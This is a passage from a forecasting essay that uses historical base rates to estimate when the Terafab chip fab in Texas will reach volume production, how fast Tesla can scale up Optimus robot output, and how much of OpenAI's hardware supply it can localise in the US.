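Changing the start date moves the forecast by four months, while changing the historical comparison moves it by about a year and a half. Only one of the nine entries falls within Musk's target of the third quarter of 2028, and it combines the earliest start with an average that includes the 1990s. October is the most sensible start date because VerWey measured from the start of construction rather than the announcement. If the concrete work hasn't begun, even October may be too early.

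A second Texas factory supports the slower estimate. Texas Instruments broke ground on its Sherman site in May 2022 (STL.News, *Texas Instruments New Fabrication Plant*) and opened the first fab there in December 2025, about 43 months later (Bach, *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site*). Texas Instruments has decades of experience and makes simpler chips than Terafab plans to. But it was probably in less of a hurry, since it builds capacity ahead of demand and has a second Sherman fab largely ready.

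### What the target would require

Musk's target leaves at most 23 and a half months from mid-October 2026. TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to reach volume production 9 to 14 months after the first machines arrive. If Terafab matched that, its building would have to be ready for machines within 9 to 14 months of starting construction. TSMC's first Arizona building took about 20 months, and Exyte's figure for Taiwan is 13 months. Terafab would therefore need to build at about Taiwanese speed and then install machines as quickly as TSMC does with a trained crew.

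The owners' own tax application seems to assume something slower. It covers the part of the first phase in one school district, where Manufacturing Dive puts capital spending at $10.3 billion. Texas values property on 1 January each year, and the application gives these taxable values:

| 1 January | Taxable value |
|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.1 billion |
| 2028 | $2.6 billion |
| 2029 | $6.6 billion |

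According to Exyte, the building makes up 20 to 30 percent of a fab's cost, or $2.1–3.1 billion of a $10.3 billion budget. The application is therefore consistent with a building that is finished at the start of 2028 but contains few machines. If most of the machines arrived after that, volume production would begin between October 2028 and March 2029 at the pace TSMC plans for its second fab, or around the end of 2029 at the pace of its first.

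Taxable value isn't the same as spending, so this is a rough indication. It differs greatly from what Musk said in October, when, according to UNN, he said Terafab would need at least tens of billions of dollars in equipment by the beginning of 2028. He may have been counting orders that suppliers would deliver later.

### How often American fabs have been this fast

A list of individual fabs can give the probability of meeting a date, which averages can't. The following table covers seven large American fabs that companies started building in 2021 or 2022.

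| Fab | Months from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 42–44 |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman | about 43 |
| Intel, Fab 52 in Arizona | about 49 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 43–59 (planned) |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 55 or more (planned) |
| Micron, Idaho | about 57 (planned, first wafers) |
| Intel, Ohio | 88 or more (planned) |

Terafab has about 26 months to reach volume production by the end of 2028, and none of the seven came close to that. This doesn't make the probability zero, because seven cases are too few. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives

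probability = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

With no successes in seven cases, the probability is 1 ÷ 9, or 11 percent. By the end of 2030, Terafab will have had about 50 months. Three of the seven fabs were producing within that time, and Samsung's might have been, so the formula gives 44 percent, or 56 percent if Samsung's is counted.

This forecast also depends on which years the base rate covers. Wolfspeed started building a fab in New York State in 2020 and opened it about two years later. The fab makes silicon carbide power chips, which are much simpler than leading-edge processors, but it took roughly another year to earn its first revenue. Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy in 2025, when the fab's output was still well below capacity. Including this fab would raise the estimated chance of an early opening but barely change the estimated chance of early volume production.

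### Adjusting for the owners

Terafab has some advantages over the seven. Its owners intend to use the chips themselves, so they don't have to wait for customers as Samsung and Intel did. They have also secured their main local tax deal. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that Grimes County waived all property tax in return for $10 million upfront and $20 million a year for 35 years.

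However, neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever run a chip factory. No data show how much time this inexperience adds, but TSMC's first Arizona fab offers a clue. It took 8 to 15 months longer to equip and bring into volume production than TSMC plans for the second, perhaps largely because it lacked a trained local crew. Adding those months to the April 2029 date from the 918-day average gives December 2029 to July 2030, close to the forecast based on the first Arizona fab alone. The extra months should not be added to that Arizona forecast, because the fab's 42 to 44 months already include them.

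Even that may be too optimistic, since TSMC already knew how to make the chips. Intel could teach Terafab's staff, but it only began producing chips on 18A, the generation before 14A, in 2025, so Terafab may have no mature 14A fab to copy.

The date has also slipped already. In May 2026, CRE Daily's *SpaceX JV Targets Texas Chip Campus Near College Station* reported that production was expected to begin in 2027 if local approvals went to plan. That date may have been for the research fab in Austin, where the first test chip is still due in 2027, rather than for Grimes County. Musk has expressed little confidence in the new target. According to The Standard, he said that volume production in late 2028 was "at least in the set of possible outcomes", which is compatible with a very low probability.

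The only other public estimate from an expert comes from TSMC's Wei, who said that fabs in general take two to three years to build. That would put the start of production between October 2028 and October 2029, but TSMC's own first fab in Arizona took longer.

| Volume production in Grimes County by | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| End of September 2028 | 3% |
| End of 2028 | 5% |
| End of 2030 | 40% |
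| End of 2032 | 65% |

The 2028 figure is below Laplace's 11 percent because the fastest of the seven fabs needed at least 15 months longer than Terafab has. The 2030 figure is slightly below the formula's range because inexperience seems likely to delay Terafab more than its ready demand speeds it up. The remaining 35 percent covers a later start, cancellation and a sale of the project. A forecaster should also decide whether chips that TSMC makes in a leased part of the building would count, because TSMC could probably start sooner.

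The next milestone is the arrival of production machines in Grimes County. If none are there by the end of 2027, meeting the September 2028 target would require installing them faster than TSMC plans to install machines next to a working fab. The Austin test chip, due in May or June 2027, is weaker evidence because it will contain only a simple memory circuit and come from a research fab at another site. Tom's Hardware relays an unofficial report that Terafab's first EUV machine was due in mid-2027, so the test chip might not use the process planned for the main factory.

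### 20,000 Optimus robots a week

ETV Bharat reports Tesla's target as 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. Musk was less definite, giving an earliest date but no latest one. He said in October 2026 that reaching the target would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026).

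Making 20,000 robots a week for a full year would yield 1.04 million, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026). IDC expects worldwide production of humanoids to be only about half that in 2030. Musk says Tesla's Fremont line is large enough to make a million a year, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026).

Tesla doesn't disclose its current output, so suppose it built 300 robots a week in September 2026, the low end of what "several hundred" might mean. To reach 20,000 a week, output would have to grow about 67-fold, or double about six times. With 15 months until the end of 2027, it would have to double every 2.5 months. Starting from 500 a week, it would have to double every 2.8 months, so the uncertainty about current output hardly matters.

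The table compares the weekly output Tesla needs with two slower paths from the same starting point. One grows 4.47-fold a year, as American tank production did in the Second World War, which is the fastest reliable rate among the wartime cases. The other doubles about every eight months, as recent humanoid shipments have.

| | Needed for the target | Wartime tank rate | Recent humanoid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
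| September 2026 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| December 2026 | 700 | 440 | 390 |
| March 2027 | 1,600 | 630 | 500 |
| June 2027 | 3,700 | 920 | 650 |
| September 2027 | 8,600 | 1,300 | 850 |
| December 2027 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |

Tesla would reach 20,000 robots a week around July 2029 at the tank rate, or in the autumn of 2030 at the recent humanoid rate. But both rates describe whole industries, and one new production line can grow much faster at first because it starts near zero. Tesla went from a few dozen Optimus robots a week to several hundred in roughly three months, so another new Tesla product is a better comparison.

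### What happened with the Model 3

Tesla started making the Model 3, its first mass-market car, at Fremont in July 2017. It planned to build 5,000 a week by the end of that year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. Its quarterly reports show what happened:

| Period | Model 3 output |
|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | 260 in the whole quarter |
| Last seven working days of 2017 | 793 |
| Last week of March 2018 | 2,020 |
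| Last week of June 2018 | 5,031 |
| October–December 2018 | about 4,700 a week on average |

Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week after about 12 months instead of 6. Reaching 10,000 a week took about 2.3 times as long as promised. Tesla first averaged that rate in the last quarter of 2020, two years late, and by then it was also counting the closely related Model Y and cars from its new factory in Shanghai.

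Multiplying the 14 months between Musk's statement and the end of 2027 by these ratios, 2 to 2.3, gives 29 to 33 months. On that basis, Optimus production would reach 20,000 a week between March and July 2029. The tank rate gives a similar date, although the agreement is partly luck.

In the first half of 2018, weekly Model 3 output doubled about every 2.25 months, slightly faster than Optimus output would need to. It then stalled near 5,000 a week, and the weekly average at the end of 2018 was below the record week in June. Optimus output would have to double at a similar rate for 15 months and reach a level four times as high. A forecaster should also specify whether one record week is enough or whether Tesla has to sustain the rate for a month or a quarter.

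### Why Optimus is harder than a car

When Tesla scaled up the Model 3, it had more than 400,000 deposits, already knew how to make cars, and could buy wheels, windows and mirrors from existing suppliers. Musk said on an earnings call transcribed by AllMind that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, and he called the robot the hardest product Tesla has ever had to scale up. Its design is still changing, particularly the hands.

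The supply of gearboxes makes the target look even less likely. Building a million humanoids a year like Denain and Rivière's model robot would take about 6 million planetary reducers, twice what the world now makes annually. Optimus may use a different mix of gears, and Tesla makes many parts itself, so existing suppliers' output isn't a hard limit. But each part Tesla makes itself needs its own production line, which also takes time to ramp up.

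The schedule is also hard to reconcile with Musk's plans for selling the robots. On the path in the table, Tesla would build about 300,000 robots between September 2026 and the end of 2027, roughly six times Counterpoint's estimate of world shipments in 2026. Yet Musk expects deliveries to outside customers to begin only around the end of 2027. Until then, Tesla would have to use most of the robots in its own factories or store them, while engineers were still redesigning the hands.

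Tesla's earlier targets for Optimus were also much too high. According to the investor site Longport, Tesla planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. Longport cites reports that Musk gave up the 2025 target mainly because of problems with the robots' hands. Even if Tesla built 500 a week throughout the second half of 2026, that would add up to only 13,000.

A reasonable central guess is that Tesla will be building about 1,500 robots a week at the end of 2027, with an 80 percent range of 500 to 5,000. The central guess lies between the two slower paths in the table. The range allows for a burst of growth like the Model 3's at the upper end, and for Tesla holding production back until the robots' hands work at the lower end. Illustrative probabilities that Tesla will have sustained 20,000 a week for a full month are 1 percent by the end of 2027, 15 percent by the end of 2029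 and 40 percent by the end of 2031. Production would reach that rate in 2029 if it grew as it did for the Model 3 or the tanks, but the last two probabilities are well below what that date would suggest because those products had buyers waiting and Optimus may not.

The first checkpoint is the end of 2026, by which time Tesla's managers wanted a line capable of building more than 1,000 robots a week. Actually building 700 a week would keep Tesla on the path in the table. Missing that wouldn't quite rule out the target, because Musk expects growth to start slowly and speed up later. But if Tesla were building only 1,000 a week in June 2027, output would then have to double every six weeks to reach the target.

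### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) invites companies to suggest American factories that could supply OpenAI. Over ten years, it wants to localise "significant portions" of the manufacturing for its devices and data centres, including components, modules and final assembly. OpenAI doesn't say what share counts as significant, whether it would measure that share in units or value, or how much it would buy.

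The request covers three groups of products:

- **Consumer devices:** final assembly and testing, circuit boards, displays, advanced chips, tooling and materials.
- **Robotics:** gearboxes, strain wave gears, motors, actuators, bearings, magnets and power electronics.
- **Data centres:** generators, transformers, backup power and cooling equipment.

Only the consumer-device list includes final assembly. The robotics list consists of parts, most of which could limit humanoid output. The data-centre list leaves out AI processors and memory, the most expensive items in a data centre, so OpenAI could get everything on it from American factories and still import most of the value of its computers.

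OpenAI issued the request in January 2026, set a June deadline for first proposals, and plans to choose suppliers in March 2027 and start joint planning that April. If nothing begins earlier, 15 of the decade's 120 months will have passed by then. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026), the company will review proposals as they arrive, so some projects may start sooner. A new component factory started in April 2027 and built in two to three years would open between the spring of 2029 and the spring of 2030, leaving about six years to increase output.

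### How fast iPhone assembly moved to India

Apple's move of iPhone assembly to India is one of the few large, well-documented cases of an electronics company shifting production to a country that made little of its product before. Apple's contractors began there in 2017 with an older, cheaper model. Press estimates, mainly from Bloomberg, give India's share of all iPhones:

| Period | Share assembled in India |
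|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1% |
| Year to March 2023 | about 7% |
| Year to March 2024 | about 14% |
| Year to March 2025 | about 20% |

India's share of iPhone output stayed tiny for the first four years, then rose by 6 or 7 points a year from 2021. It reached a fifth nearly eight years after the first Indian iPhone. JPMorgan analysts forecast in 2022 that India would make a quarter of all iPhones by 2025. They were close, which suggests outsiders can forecast such a shift reasonably well once it is under way.

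If OpenAI's suppliers start assembling devices in the United States in mid-2028, they would have seven and a half years before the ten-year period ends in January 2036. India's share was about 20 percent that long after assembly began there.

Several differences would change that figure. Wages are much lower in India than in the United States, and India offered government payments tied to output. The contractors who moved there also already assembled phones in huge numbers. But Apple had to move work out of Chinese factories that ran well, while OpenAI had no consumer device on sale when it issued the request, so it could choose an American site for a new product from the start. A small company could also reach a share of 100 percent by assembling all of a low-volume product in the United States, without creating much of an industry.

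A second comparison is with American attempts at electronics assembly, which have had mixed results. Motorola opened a smartphone plant in Fort Worth, Texas, in 2013 and closed it the following year after weak sales and high costs. Apple has assembled the Mac Pro desktop computer in Austin since 2013. Foxconn never made the panels it promised in Wisconsin. Three well-known examples can't give a reliable success rate, but the only attempt that lasted was for an expensive product made in small numbers.

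### Parts are harder to move than assembly

Assembly is only a small part of what goes into a phone. An iPhone assembled in India still contains mostly imported parts, and press estimates of the value added in India have generally been no more than about a fifth. A country's share of the total value is roughly

share of value = share of units assembled there × local share of each unit's value

If India assembles a fifth of all iPhones and adds a fifth of the value of each, it would account for only about 4 percent of the value of all iPhones, not counting any Indian parts in phones assembled elsewhere. Similarly, if OpenAI announced that it assembles half its devices in America, the share of manufacturing done there could be much smaller.

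The prospects also differ greatly among the products on OpenAI's list. The table gives illustrative probabilities that American factories will supply at least half of OpenAI's purchases in January 2036, measured by value, or by units for final assembly.

| Product group | Illustrative probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling equipment | 70% | American factories already make much of it |
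| Gearboxes, motors and magnets for robots | 30% | New plants are possible, but Asian suppliers are cheaper |
| Final assembly of consumer devices | 25% | High wages, and only 20% on the Indian precedent |
| Displays, circuit boards and other device parts | 5% | Suppliers are concentrated in Asia |

Power and cooling equipment is the easiest because it is heavy and because companies such as Caterpillar, Cummins and Trane already make generators or chillers in the United States. Transformers are the main uncertainty, since the country imports most of its largest ones.

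For robot parts, the answer depends on how many robots OpenAI builds. One American gearbox plant might cover most of OpenAI's needs at a few thousand robots a year, but not at a million. The magnets are more promising, provided MP Materials has some to spare once its second American plant opens.

Whether OpenAI will localise "significant portions" of its manufacturing is a separate question, and the probability depends on what that phrase means. On a loose reading, buying American generators and cooling equipment might be enough, and the probability would be around 90 percent. If the phrase means half the value of everything OpenAI buys, including AI chips and memory, the probability is perhaps 10 percent.

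The next milestone is the choice of suppliers in March 2027. A list of partners would be weak evidence, because companies often announce partnerships before they agree on prices or quantities. Contracts that commit OpenAI to buy a stated number of parts from a named site would justify raising the probabilities, especially for gearboxes, whose suppliers have the most reason to fear that the orders won't come.
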